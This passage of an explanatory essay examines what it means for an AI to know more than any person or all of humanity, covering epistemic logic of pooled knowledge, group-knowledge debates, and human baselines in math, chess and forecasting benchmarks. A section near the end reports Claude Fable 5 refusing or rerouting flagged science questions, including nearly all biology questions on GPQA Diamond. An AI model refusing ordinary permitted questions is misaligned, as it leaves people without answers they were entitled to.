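A group can rule out any world that at least one of its members can rule out. The worlds that remain open for a group *G* are therefore the ones that all its members leave open:

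*P*(*G*) = *P*(*a*) ∩ *P*(*b*) ∩ *P*(*c*) ∩ …

A statement belongs to the group's pooled knowledge if it is true in every world in *P*(*G*).

*Comparing Knowledge* (Baltag and Smets, 2025) illustrates the definition with a closed box that contains a penny and a quarter. Alice has learned which side of the penny faces up, and Bob has learned which side of the quarter does. Suppose we add an AI that has learned both, and that both coins show heads. In the table, the penny comes first.

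| Party | Worlds left open |
|---|---|
| Alice | heads–heads, heads–tails |
| Bob | heads–heads, tails–heads |
| Alice and Bob together | heads–heads |
| The AI | heads–heads |

Baltag and Smets compare people and groups by comparing these sets. In their notation, the party on the left is the one that knows more:

- ***A* ≼ *B*:** *A* knows at least as much as *B*. Every world that *A* leaves open is one that *B* leaves open too, so *A* knows everything *B* knows. This relation is called inclusion.
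- ***A* ≺ *B*:** *A* knows strictly more than *B*. *A* knows everything *B* knows, but *B* does not know everything *A* knows.
- ***A* ≡ *B*:** *A* and *B* are equivalent. Each knows everything the other knows.
- ***A* ⊥ *B*:** *A* and *B* are incomparable. Each knows something the other does not.

The symbols look like "less than" signs, which makes sense because whoever knows more leaves fewer worlds open.

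In the coin example, AI ≺ Alice and AI ≺ Bob, because the AI knows about both coins and each person knows about only one. Alice ⊥ Bob, because each knows about a coin that the other doesn't. But AI ≡ {Alice, Bob}, so the AI knows no more than the two of them together. The AI does know that both coins show heads, which neither person knows. It is therefore true that the AI knows more than any human in the example, and even that it knows something no human knows, but Alice and Bob could catch up by telling each other about their coins.

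The AI's advantage over Alice also disappears if each of them teams up with Bob, since both teams then know everything about the coins. Adding people to a group doesn't always enlarge the pool. Baltag and Smets include a third person, Charles, who knows only whether the coins match. Any two of the three can work out the state of the box, so the third contributes nothing. Baltag and Smets call such a person an "epistemic free-rider". The size of humanity's pool therefore depends on how much people's knowledge differs, as well as how many people there are.

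Inclusion, like the scratch test for minerals, compares without a unit, so it avoids the problems of counting truths or bits. But it is very demanding. If an AI knows all of medicine but not what is in your kitchen cupboard, you and the AI are incomparable, because each of you knows something the other doesn't. The same is true of almost any AI and almost any person, so to say that the AI knows more, we have to either go back to measuring amounts or name a subject. Baltag and Smets concede that knowing at least as much "about everything" is hard to achieve, and they are working on a version of the logic that compares knowledge of a particular topic.

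### From each person to everyone together

One theorem in this logic seems to close the gap between the claim about one person and the claim about all of humanity. If *B* knows at least as much as *C*, and at least as much as *E*, then *B* knows at least as much as *C* and *E* together:

(*B* ≼ *C* and *B* ≼ *E*) if and only if *B* ≼ *C* ∪ *E*

Suppose the AI knows at least as much as Alice and at least as much as Bob. Then any world that the AI leaves open is one that Alice and Bob each leave open too. They can't rule out such a world by pooling their knowledge, so the pair can't rule out anything that the AI leaves open.

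The same argument works for any number of people. An AI that knew everything each of the world's 8 billion people knows would know at least as much as they would if they pooled their knowledge. It would not necessarily know more, as the coin example shows.

This theorem doesn't apply to an AI that merely knows a greater amount than each person, as Hinton said GPT-4 does, because people may still know things that the AI doesn't. Suppose that an AI can answer 90 questions out of 100, while Alice can answer the first 50 and Bob the last 50. The AI knows far more answers than either of them, but together they know all 100, including the 10 that the AI lacks.

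The theorem also assumes perfect deduction. In the possible-worlds definition, anyone who knows some facts knows everything that follows from them, since the consequences are true in every world where the facts are true. Real reasoners miss consequences, and the theorem fails for an AI that has stored the notes of the pharmacist, the nurse and the doctor but has never connected them. This AI knows everything that each of the three knows, but it does not know that the patient has swallowed something he is allergic to, which is part of their pooled knowledge.

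Mathematics causes the same problem here as it did for Treanor's distance measure, because an AI that proved a famous conjecture would know nothing outside humanity's pool. One could avoid this by limiting the pool to what people would work out with a stated amount of effort, such as a month of discussion among the relevant experts, but whether the AI knew more than humanity would then depend on the limit.

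Crescenzi (2024), in *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection*, shows that the standard definition can fail when people reason imperfectly. His example has two possible states, which can be pictured as a fire and no fire. Whenever there is a fire, Bob knows it. When there is no fire, he remains unsure, because it never occurs to him that he would have known about one. Carol reasons perfectly but has no information about the state. When there is no fire, neither of them can rule one out alone, so by the standard definition they can't rule one out together. But if Bob tells Carol everything he knows, she will realise that there is no fire and tell him.

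Crescenzi therefore defines pooled knowledge as what people come to know by talking freely and honestly. He proves that in some groups, no member can make every inference the others can. Even a member who learned everything the others knew at the start might miss a conclusion, and two members may have to share their conclusions in a second round of conversation. Likewise, an AI that had read what everyone knew but reasoned differently from them might miss some of what they could work out by talking.

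### Who can tell which side knows more

Baltag and Smets also ask whether the two parties can find out how their knowledge compares. They begin with people who always know whether or not they know something.

Suppose Alice and Bob have both learned that the coins are not both tails. The penny shows tails and the quarter shows heads. Alice sees the penny and works out that the quarter must be heads, so she knows everything about the box. She also knows that Bob can't work out the penny from seeing heads on the quarter, so she knows that she knows more than he does.

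Bob knows that Alice has seen the penny and that he hasn't, so he knows that she knows something he doesn't. But if the penny showed heads, Alice couldn't tell what the quarter showed, and the two of them would be incomparable. Since Bob can't rule this out, he doesn't know that Alice knows everything he knows.

So a party that knows strictly more than another can tell that it does. The other party can tell only that it does not know everything the first one knows, and it may be unable to tell whether it knows strictly less or the two are incomparable. Baltag and Smets give the example of a hacking victim, who typically does not know that someone else now has all of their data. If two parties are incomparable, neither may know it, as would be the case for Alice and Bob if both coins showed heads.

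If the weaker party learns that the other party knows at least as much as it does, the stronger party knows this too, because it knows everything the weaker party knows.

Neither a person nor an AI can realistically know exactly what they don't know, so even the one that knows more may not realize it. If an AI gives someone a series of impressive answers, they can conclude that it knows things they don't, but not that it knows everything they do. To find out whether it does, they would have to question it about what they know themselves.

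### Conclusions that nobody has drawn

Scientists publish far more than any of them can read, so the published record has implications that nobody has noticed. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson called these "undiscovered public knowledge". They can arise when someone could learn something useful by reading two sets of articles together, but neither set cites the other and no other article cites both. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call such sets complementary and noninteractive.

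Swanson's best-known example concerns Raynaud's disease, in which the blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about software for making such discoveries, describes his method. In the articles on Raynaud's, he found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. He then searched for articles on these blood properties that didn't mention Raynaud's and learned that eating fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. This suggested that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, which nobody had proposed before. There were about 2,000 articles on Raynaud's and 1,000 on fish oil, so comparing every article on one subject with every article on the other would have meant going through two million pairs.

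Researchers at Albany Medical College later tested fish oil on 32 Raynaud's patients. According to *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, they randomly assigned patients to take twelve capsules a day of fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew who was taking which. Swanson reported that the researchers concluded fish oil may help patients tolerate cold and delay the narrowing of their blood vessels. The benefit seems limited to people whose Raynaud's does not come from another disease.

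The articles Swanson found in the library gave good grounds for the hypothesis that fish oil helps with Raynaud's, but the conclusion did not strictly follow from them. Fish oil might have changed the blood without helping the patients, or helped too little to matter, and it took a trial to find out. By the logicians' definition, then, humanity did not yet know in 1985 that fish oil helps these patients.

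Plausible connections of this kind are also very common. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that listed everything indirectly linked to Raynaud's in the medical literature. Fish oil ranked 1,025th by number of intermediate links and 1,512th by another measure. Gordon and Lindsay (1996) replicated Swanson's discovery in *Toward discovery support systems*, but they knew what they were looking for. Someone starting from the disease alone would have to choose among more than a thousand candidates, most of which might lead nowhere.

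Undiscovered public knowledge includes more than undrawn conclusions. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* adds weak, independent pieces of evidence that become convincing only when someone collects them, and refutations that nobody has noticed. A doctor might, for example, still believe a claim that was disproved years ago in a journal she doesn't read.

Some published facts are also very hard to find. Bawden, in *Forgotten and undiscovered knowledge*, recalls a search that found one important piece of information only in an out-of-date printed reference book that had survived largely by chance. *Wait, what?*, an article on gaps in the scholarly record, explains that smaller organisations' self-published reports are often missing from the services librarians use to search. Anyone who defines humanity's knowledge as the public record should therefore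 say how much searching is allowed, and whether the record includes only what the documents state or also what a reader could infer from them.

### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Much of what people know is never recorded. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this the centre of his case against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that an economy depends not only on scientific knowledge but also on knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which vessel is about to sail half empty, an estate agent knows which house is about to come up for sale, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Almost everyone has some advantage over everyone else because they know things about their own situation that nobody else does.

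Hayek thought that planners could never collect this knowledge. There is too much of it, it changes hourly, and statistics leave out the details that make it useful. The half-empty ship would have sailed before a ministry learned about it. He argued that prices let people act on one another's knowledge without learning it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it, though hardly any of them know why.

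The shipper's knowledge belongs to the union and to the pool, but an AI that learns from text will have it only if someone writes it down, and even then the record will soon be out of date. Facts like the half-empty ship matter more than the contents of a cupboard because money and sometimes lives depend on them, so not everything missing from books is trivial.

Other knowledge stays out of the record because people can't fully put it into words. Foster and Gillett studied how they themselves catch cicadas for research in Australia. They find a population by recognising the males' call pattern, then follow the sound of a single insect until they are close enough to net it. A beginner can read a description of the call, but learns to follow it by practising among people who already can.

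Logicians disagree about whether the pool should include what people can't say. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) contrasts two definitions. Under the possible-worlds definition, a group can rule out any world that one of its members can rule out, even if that member can't tell the others which world it is. Under the "full communication" definition, the pool contains only what follows from sentences that the members know and could say to one another. The difference matters when people lack the words for what they know. These logics deal only with knowing *that* something is so, and skills like catching cicadas would need a separate account of what a group can do.

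Galimullin and Kuijer distinguish twelve versions of pooled knowledge, which differ, for example, in whether people speak in turn and whether everyone or only one person must learn the result. They also note that pooling knowledge can make some of it false. Suppose Bob knows there will be a surprise party, and Alice knows that nobody has told her about one. Their combined knowledge implies that there will be a party Alice doesn't know about, but once Bob tells her, she does know. Pooled knowledge therefore has to describe how things stood before anyone shared anything.

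### Experts who contradict each other

Knowledge must be true, so two people can't know opposite things. If one doctor believes a patient has measles and another believes he doesn't, only one of them can know. The union of what people know therefore contains no contradictions, but nobody can write it down without first deciding which experts are right.

Pooling what people believe, instead of what they know, fails when their beliefs conflict. The first doctor leaves open only worlds in which the patient has measles, and the second only worlds in which he does not. No world belongs to both sets, so *P*(*G*) is empty. A statement belongs to the pool unless it is false in some world in *P*(*G*). Since there are no such worlds, the two doctors' pool would contain every statement, including false ones. Baltag and Smets prevent this by assuming that nobody rules out the actual world.

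In practice, people often treat the majority opinion of experts as what humanity knows, but that opinion is sometimes wrong. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, while Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two researchers in Australia, correctly argued that bacteria caused many of them. If their evidence was already strong enough to count as knowledge, the union of human knowledge included the cause of these ulcers years before the textbooks did.

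An examiner who marks answers against expert consensus can never find that an AI knows better than the consensus. In 1984, such an examiner would have marked an AI wrong for saying that bacteria cause many stomach ulcers, which experts now accept.

### Whether a society can know what no member knows

All the definitions so far start with what individuals know, but the philosopher Alexander Bird starts with the group. In *Knowing Science*, he holds that scientific knowledge is something the scientific community knows as a whole. He and the philosopher Jennifer Lackey disagree about whether the community can know something that no scientist knows.

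Much of their dispute is about two imaginary scientists, whom Povich describes in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*. Dr. Q. is a recluse who makes a discovery and dies without telling anyone. She knew it, but Bird says the scientific community never did. Dr. N. publishes her discovery in a reputable journal, but after her death everyone forgets it. According to Bird, the community still knows what she discovered, because scientists can look it up.

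In Bird's view, a group can know things in this way if it regularly produces statements, has methods for filtering out false ones, and uses the results in its decisions or in further research. Science does this through publication and peer review. If he is right, the union is the wrong definition of what science knows, because it includes Dr. Q.'s discovery while she is alive and leaves out Dr. N.'s once everyone has forgotten it.

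Lackey objects that if you know something, it is reasonable to act on it. A group can act only through its members, and no living scientist is aware of Dr. N.'s result. If the community approved a drug whose safety depended on that result, it would be right only by luck. Lackey concludes that the community is in a position to know the result but does not know it.

Povich replies that the community in Lackey's example doesn't act *on* Dr. N.'s result, because the article plays no part in the decision. He imagines a case in which it does. One automated system checks old publications and finds Dr. N.'s article, and a second system uses it to recommend a drug. An official approves the drug without hearing of the result. Povich thinks the community then acts on its knowledge, and does so reasonably, though no person is aware of what it knows.

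Lackey also considers a case in which most scientists come to believe the opposite of what Dr. N. found, and teach it, publish it and approve drugs based on it. She argues that the community then believes the opposite too, which undermines its supposed knowledge of Dr. N.'s result. Povich thinks the availability of Dr. N.'s result may instead undermine what the scientists believe, because the result is true, came from a reliable method and is easy to look up.

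In *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, Hiller and Randall defend a view close to Bird's with a more realistic example, a team on the US Navy ship USS Palau. Each member contributes one piece of information about the ship's position. None of them knows where the ship is, yet the crew steers it successfully.

In another example, the 47 members of a United Nations commission separately enter population data into a computer. The computer calculates that a birth rate is rising and automatically sends this finding to a newspaper, though no member is aware of it. Lackey compares this to an automatic door opening, and doubts that the commission has done anything. She adds that if the members had to vote on a policy that depended on the birth rate, the finding would not affect their votes. Hiller and Randall answer that the commission can know something and still fail to use it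 in a surprise vote, just as a person caught off guard may fail to recall a fact they know. The members could agree beforehand to increase funding if the computer finds a rise, and the finding would then determine what they do.

On Lackey's account, a group believes something only if at least some of the members responsible for its beliefs believe it too. Koscholke has proposed a counterexample, in which a group knows something that no member believes. *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* takes the middle position that some of what a group knows goes beyond its members' knowledge but still depends on facts about those members.

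This dispute can determine whether an AI knows something that humanity doesn't. Suppose a language model learned Dr. N.'s forgotten result from its training text and can recall it. If Bird is right, humanity has known the result all along, but if Lackey is right, the model knows something that no human or human group knows. People who don't want their claim to depend on this dispute can state whether forgotten publications count as human knowledge.

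Bird's side of the argument also makes it hard to separate the AI from humanity. The commission's computer and Povich's automated systems are part of what enables a group to know things, and an AI that people use for research seems to be the same kind of device. In Baltag and Smets's logic, a group always knows at least as much as any part of it, so if the AI counts as part of humanity, it can never know more than humanity does. The comparison makes sense only if the human side excludes the AI, and anyone making it must also decide which other machines and databases count as part of the human side.

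## Choosing the people and the test conditions

We can't give a test to all of humanity, so researchers compare an AI with a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same test under stated conditions. The baseline may come from average adults, specialists, the best person alive at the task, or the combined answers of many people. The same AI score can be above some of these baselines and below others.

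### Five people and ten questions

Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara, Dan, Eve and an AI take a ten-question test. Ticks mark correct answers.

| Question | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan | Eve | People correct | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 5 | ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 5 | ✓ |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | | | | 2 | ✓ |
| 4 | | | ✓ | ✓ | | 2 | ✓ |
| 5 | ✓ | | | | ✓ | 2 | ✓ |
| 6 | | ✓ | | | | 1 | ✓ |
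| 7 | | | ✓ | | | 1 | ✓ |
| 8 | | | | ✓ | | 1 | |
| 9 | | | | | ✓ | 1 | |
| 10 | | | | | | 0 | |
| **Score** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | | 7 |

Each person scores 4, so the AI beats all of them. If the group votes and an answer needs three supporters to pass, the group gets only the first two questions right. Its score of 2 is lower than any member's, because on most questions only one or two people know the answer. But for each of the first nine questions, at least one person answered correctly, so the union scores 9 and beats the AI.

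The group's score depends on the voting rule. Suppose the most popular answer wins, even without a majority. If the people who don't know an answer all write down different wrong ones, the two who know the answer to question 3 win the vote, and the same happens on questions 4 and 5, so the group scores 5. But if the other three share a misconception, they outvote the two who are right.

A real group may not score as much as its union. Dan is the only one who gets question 8 right, so the others have to recognise that they should trust him. They could do that if they knew who specialised in what, as hospital staff do. If Dan gives way to the majority, the group might score less than 9. A team that talks might also score 10, if two members can answer question 10 by pooling what they know.

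Lucky guesses inflate the union as well. If five people guess independently on a test with four options per question, at least one will be right on about 76% of the questions (1 − 0.75⁵). With ten people, the figure is about 94%. A high union score is therefore impressive only if the questions are hard to guess.

In the example, the AI answers only questions that somebody in the group can also answer. If it had answered question 10 instead of question 7, it would still score 7 to the union's 9, but each side would know something the other didn't, so they would be incomparable.

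Five people are also only a sample of humanity. Most benchmarks come with an answer key written by people, so someone knows the answer to nearly every question. If we include those people, the union of everyone's correct answers covers close to 100% of the questions, and an AI can do little better than tie. Such a test can show that an AI knows more than any one person, but hardly that it knows more than everyone together.

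### Average adults, specialists and the best person

Researchers comparing AI with ordinary people have to decide which people to include. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes using a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, and reporting the percentage of them that an AI outperforms. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a somewhat different standard, the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult".

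"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), an earlier framework from the same company, compares AI only with people who have the relevant skill. For example, it would judge an AI's English writing against adults who are literate and fluent in English. Its levels use percentiles, so a system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90% of the comparison group.

| Level | Minimum performance |
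|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults |

The fourth level was originally called "Virtuoso", and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) restates the thresholds under the new name. An AI must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to earn it as a general system, so it may still do badly on some. In September 2023, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues rated the best language models as Emerging overall, but Competent at a few tasks such as writing short essays.

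The same percentile can mean different things in different groups. If fewer than one adult in a hundred is a doctor, and every doctor does better on a medical exam than every non-doctor, then even the worst doctor is above the 99th percentile of adults. An AI that "outperforms 99% of people" on the exam might be no better than that doctor. The 99th percentile of skilled adults, here doctors, is a much higher standard.

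The difference is also large between two highly educated groups. On GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, experts with PhDs answer 65% correctly, while skilled non-experts manage only 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. An AI that scored 50% would know more science than the non-experts but less than the experts.

Someone can make an AI look good or bad, without saying anything false, by choosing which people to compare it with. Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, runs a regular forecasting competition called the Metaculus Cup, which AI systems (bots) can also enter. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in spring 2026 one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, which puts it in the top 3%. But only 54 forecasters had made predictions on more than three quarters of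 the questions, and among those the bot also ranked 33rd, which is below the middle.

None of these baselines tests the claim that an AI knows more than *any* human, because the AI would have to beat the best person, whom a random sample will almost certainly miss. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring an AI to match the highest score in their sample, but point out that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. One exceptional participant can set the maximum, and it tends to rise as the sample grows. Researchers could invite the best people instead. This is easy in chess, where players have ratings, but much harder for knowledge in general, because nobody ranks people by how much they know.

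One could also add up the scores of the best specialist in each subject. This is a reasonable standard, but no single person could meet it, because it combines the knowledge of a team, such as a cardiologist, a tax lawyer and a historian of China who each answer the questions in their own field.

### A mathematics competition between teams

Epoch AI, a research organisation, had to make most of these choices when it held a human competition in 2025 on FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics questions. About forty people took part, according to its report *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* Some were undergraduates with strong records in mathematics competitions, and others were specialists, typically with a PhD or working towards one. They formed eight teams of four or five, and each team had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions.

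| | Share of questions solved |
|---|---|
| Average team | 19% |
| o4-mini, an OpenAI model | 22% |
| At least one of the eight teams | 35% |

The model solved five questions, or 22%. Most teams solved between 13% and 26%, so the model beat the average team but not the best one. The teams together solved eight, counting every question that at least one team solved, and those eight included all five that the model solved.

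Epoch AI considers both human figures misleading. The average is too low because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects (topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory), and the union is too high because it counts up to eight human attempts at each question, while the model had one. The fair figure is probably between 20% and 30%, a range that includes the model's score.

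Estimating how people would do on the whole benchmark is even harder. The hardest questions made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the 300 questions then in FrontierMath. Adjusting for this raises the average team's score to about 30% and the union's to 52%. But the same adjustment gives o4-mini a score of about 37% on the whole benchmark, and it scored 19%. The easier questions in the competition may have been unusually easy, in which case the adjusted human scores are also too high.

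FrontierMath covers so many branches of mathematics that no one can know the latest work in all of them, and Epoch AI thought AI systems were already "vastly more knowledgeable than even the most erudite human mathematicians". It wanted the competition to compare reasoning, so it chose questions that needed less background or suited the specialists taking part. This removed much of the model's advantage in knowledge. Epoch AI thought AI was very likely already superhuman on the full range of questions. The near-tie therefore doesn't count against Hinton's claim that a model knows more than any person.

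The model's score is also long out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that the human competition did not include. The teams' scores are no longer a good guide to how people compare with the best AI, but the competition still shows how much the human score depends on the way it is counted. It nearly doubled when it included every question that at least one team solved, instead of the average team's result. Combining AI models' results in the same way would have changed nothing at the time, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five questions as o4-mini.

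### The world votes on a chess move

In June 1999, Garry Kasparov, then widely considered the best chess player in the world, began a game over the internet against the "World Team". More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and the team played whichever move got the most votes, even without a majority. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. He wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

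In 1996, Anatoly Karpov easily beat a crowd of online voters. The organisers of Garry Kasparov's 1999 game against the World Team wanted to avoid another rout, so they recruited four strong teenage players to recommend moves, set up a discussion forum, and gave voters 18 hours to choose each move. One of the four, 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a record of possible continuations and added the suggestions and refutations that others posted. The voters chose her recommendation every time from the 10th move to the 50th. Nobody had played her 10th move in a recorded game before. The World Team was working more like a group of analysts than a crowd of independent voters, which is probably why it did so much better than Karpov's opponents.

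In 2025, Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked chess player, drew against a team of more than 143,000 people that chose its moves by vote. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the team had five coaches and posted over 30,000 comments in six weeks. On the team's fifth move, 35% of the voters chose a move that would have lost a piece, and it fell only 700 votes short of being played. If 351 people who voted for the move that was played had switched, Carlsen would have been a piece ahead almost at once, whatever the best members of the team knew.

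The players cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves, or about 16,000 per move, so most of those who had signed up did not vote on a typical move. "The World" was a changing group of volunteers. If beating a vote were enough to be smarter than humanity, Kasparov would have been smarter than humanity at chess in 1999. When Musk says that AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively, he presumably means a humanity that is better organised than these voters were.

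### Single forecasts and combined forecasts

A group whose members give probabilities can do better by averaging them than by voting. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one doctor gives a patient a 60% chance of recovering, another gives 100%, and the patient recovers. Their scores are 0.16 and 0, which average 0.08. If they had averaged their forecasts to 80%, they would have scored 0.04. The averaged forecast's score is never worse than the average of the individual scores, though it can be worse than the best of them, as it is here.

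It is therefore harder for one AI to beat a combined human forecast than to beat a typical forecaster. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. A reader commenting on the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* called this unfair and suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people.

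By October 2025, AI had overtaken the general public's median forecast on ForecastBench, but GPT-4.5 still trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081 (lower is better). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, combines forecasts from several models, so the reader's objection applies less to it.

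Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the comparison was too easy for the AI. Its *Not So Fast* says the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, working largely alone and hardly updating them, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. It also cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently did better than individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the human forecasts are old and that its statistical method for comparing them with newer AI forecasts becomes less reliable over time. So the AI systems have probably matched the combined forecasts of people who worked largely alone, which is different from matching a team.

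Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters are shown the market price. That price reflects many people's bets, so it is also a combined human forecast, and a very good one. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 entrants and found that none reliably beat the price they were shown, after allowing for the number of entrants. The two that came closest were one of Cassi AI's systems and the superforecasters' median. An AI could do well on these questions by staying close to the price, but it would then be relying on the knowledge of the people it is supposed to be competing with. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

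On Metaculus, people and bots forecast the same events before they happen. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten Metaculus Pros, top forecasters selected by the site, beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The Pros had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

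Four of the ten Pros still finished ahead of every bot in the individual ranking, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. So by late 2026, AI was level with the Pros as a team, as far as anyone could tell, but had not beaten the best of them individually. One might expect the opposite from Musk's forecasts, in which AI passes each person first and humanity years later.

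A bigger group does not always forecast better. A team of all 274 bots lost to the Pros by 12.08 points per question because the weaker bots made its average forecast less accurate. Averaging the forecasts of eight billion people would probably weaken the human side in the same way, so ten carefully chosen people may be harder for an AI to beat than all of humanity.

The result also depends on which AI takes part. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a system from the forecasting company Preseen came third in the same spring 2026 Cup in which Metaculus's bot came 33rd. De Neufville has been working with Preseen. In August, a bot was leading the summer Cup, and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

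### Time, tools and attempts

Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and AI the same instructions, answer format, and access to tools. But the same conditions can suit one side better than the other.

**Time.** In the FrontierMath competition, o4-mini took about 5 to 20 minutes per problem. The teams had 270 minutes for 23 questions, or 47 to 59 person-minutes per question, depending on team size. In a later survey, participants reported spending an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. Epoch AI thinks people might have done substantially better with more time, and mentions research on machine learning tasks in which AI stopped improving after a while but people kept improving. A time limit suits a test of recall, since we either remember a fact quickly or not at all. But it can hide much of what people can work out, since a specialist might solve a problem in a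 month that she could not solve in an afternoon.

People may give up on a hard question if they have no reason to continue. Epoch AI offered prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400 to the top three teams and $150 to each of the other participants. It also gave two points for each advanced question and one for each general question, to discourage teams from spending all their time on the easier general questions. A different reward might have led them to solve different questions.

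**Web access and other tools.** Neither side should be able to search the web if the claim is about factual recall, but both should if it is about what someone can find out with an AI's help. It is harder to separate an AI from its tools when search and other software are built into the product. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product as people use it, although they admit that this is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. The additions can matter a lot. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the five best bots in one tournament outscored plain versions of their models by 5 to 11 points per question, and equates this to about nine months of progress in the models themselves.

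Counting a question as solved if any of eight teams solved it is like running a model eight times and keeping the best answer. A fair comparison would give the model eight attempts too, or give each side one. Extra attempts are also less useful in practice than on a test, where the examiner has the answer key. If a doctor offers eight diagnoses and one is correct, someone still has to work out which one.

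Outsiders may not know how many attempts an AI system made. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce the problems their systems solve but not the ones they fail to solve. Companies also often leave out the cost and how much mathematicians helped. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark gives every model the same 68 problems, a budget of $300 for each, and no human guidance. Human baselines need similar rules. In Kasparov's 1999 game against the World Team, some team members analysed positions with chess software and Kasparov at times consulted two other players, so the game did not strictly compare one unaided person with an unaided crowd.

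**Help from AI.** Epoch AI barred its teams from using generative AI. Professional forecasters on Metaculus do use language models, so AI may account for part of the human score in that comparison. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which those who had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo forecast 24% to 28% more accurately. Letting people use AI is sensible when testing whether human experts still add anything. It can't show whether the AI knows more than they do, because people who can consult the AI should do at least about as well as it does, provided they recognise when it is right.

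### When the AI refuses to answer

A model may also decline to answer some questions because its developer considers them dangerous. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had separate software that screened questions on subjects including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. If the software flagged a question, the system either refused it or passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports the results when the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, the 198 most difficult GPQA questions.

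When Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, the combined score was 93.18%, the second highest of any model. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score was 55.56%, and the model fell to 94th place. The experts scored 65% on GPQA, so whether the AI knows more science than an expert by this test depends on how refusals are scored.

Neither score measures what Fable 5 knows. The first includes answers from another model, and the second counts refusals as failures. A doctor who refuses to reveal a patient's diagnosis still knows what it is. We could leave out the refused questions, but they include nearly all the biology questions, so the result would be a different test, and we would need the experts' scores on only the remaining questions. Counting refusals as failures does make sense for someone who wants help with a biology question, because that person gets no answer.

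The problem is easy to miss in an overall score. Across all of Vals AI's tests, counting refusals as failures lowered the model's main index only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

### What to report about a human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI can do in chemistry and biology, lists what readers need to know about a human baseline:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had, and how the researchers recruited them
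- how the people scored, and why the researchers chose that way of summarising the scores if it differs from the one they used for the AI
- what resources the people could use
- how their test differed from the AI's

Under the standard, researchers who don't include a human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible, and provide some other point of comparison.

Few benchmarks provide this much detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed the reports on 101 benchmarks in a widely used collection, most of them for AI that answers questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Readers of the other 48 can't tell whether people had ten seconds or an hour for each question.

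## Testing factual recall

When Hinton said that GPT-4 knows more than any person, he was mostly talking about factual recall. This is the easiest kind of knowledge to test, because the examiner only has to ask questions and mark the answers. But the result depends on which facts the examiner asks about, what help the test-takers get, and how many points they lose for a wrong answer.

### Building a fair test

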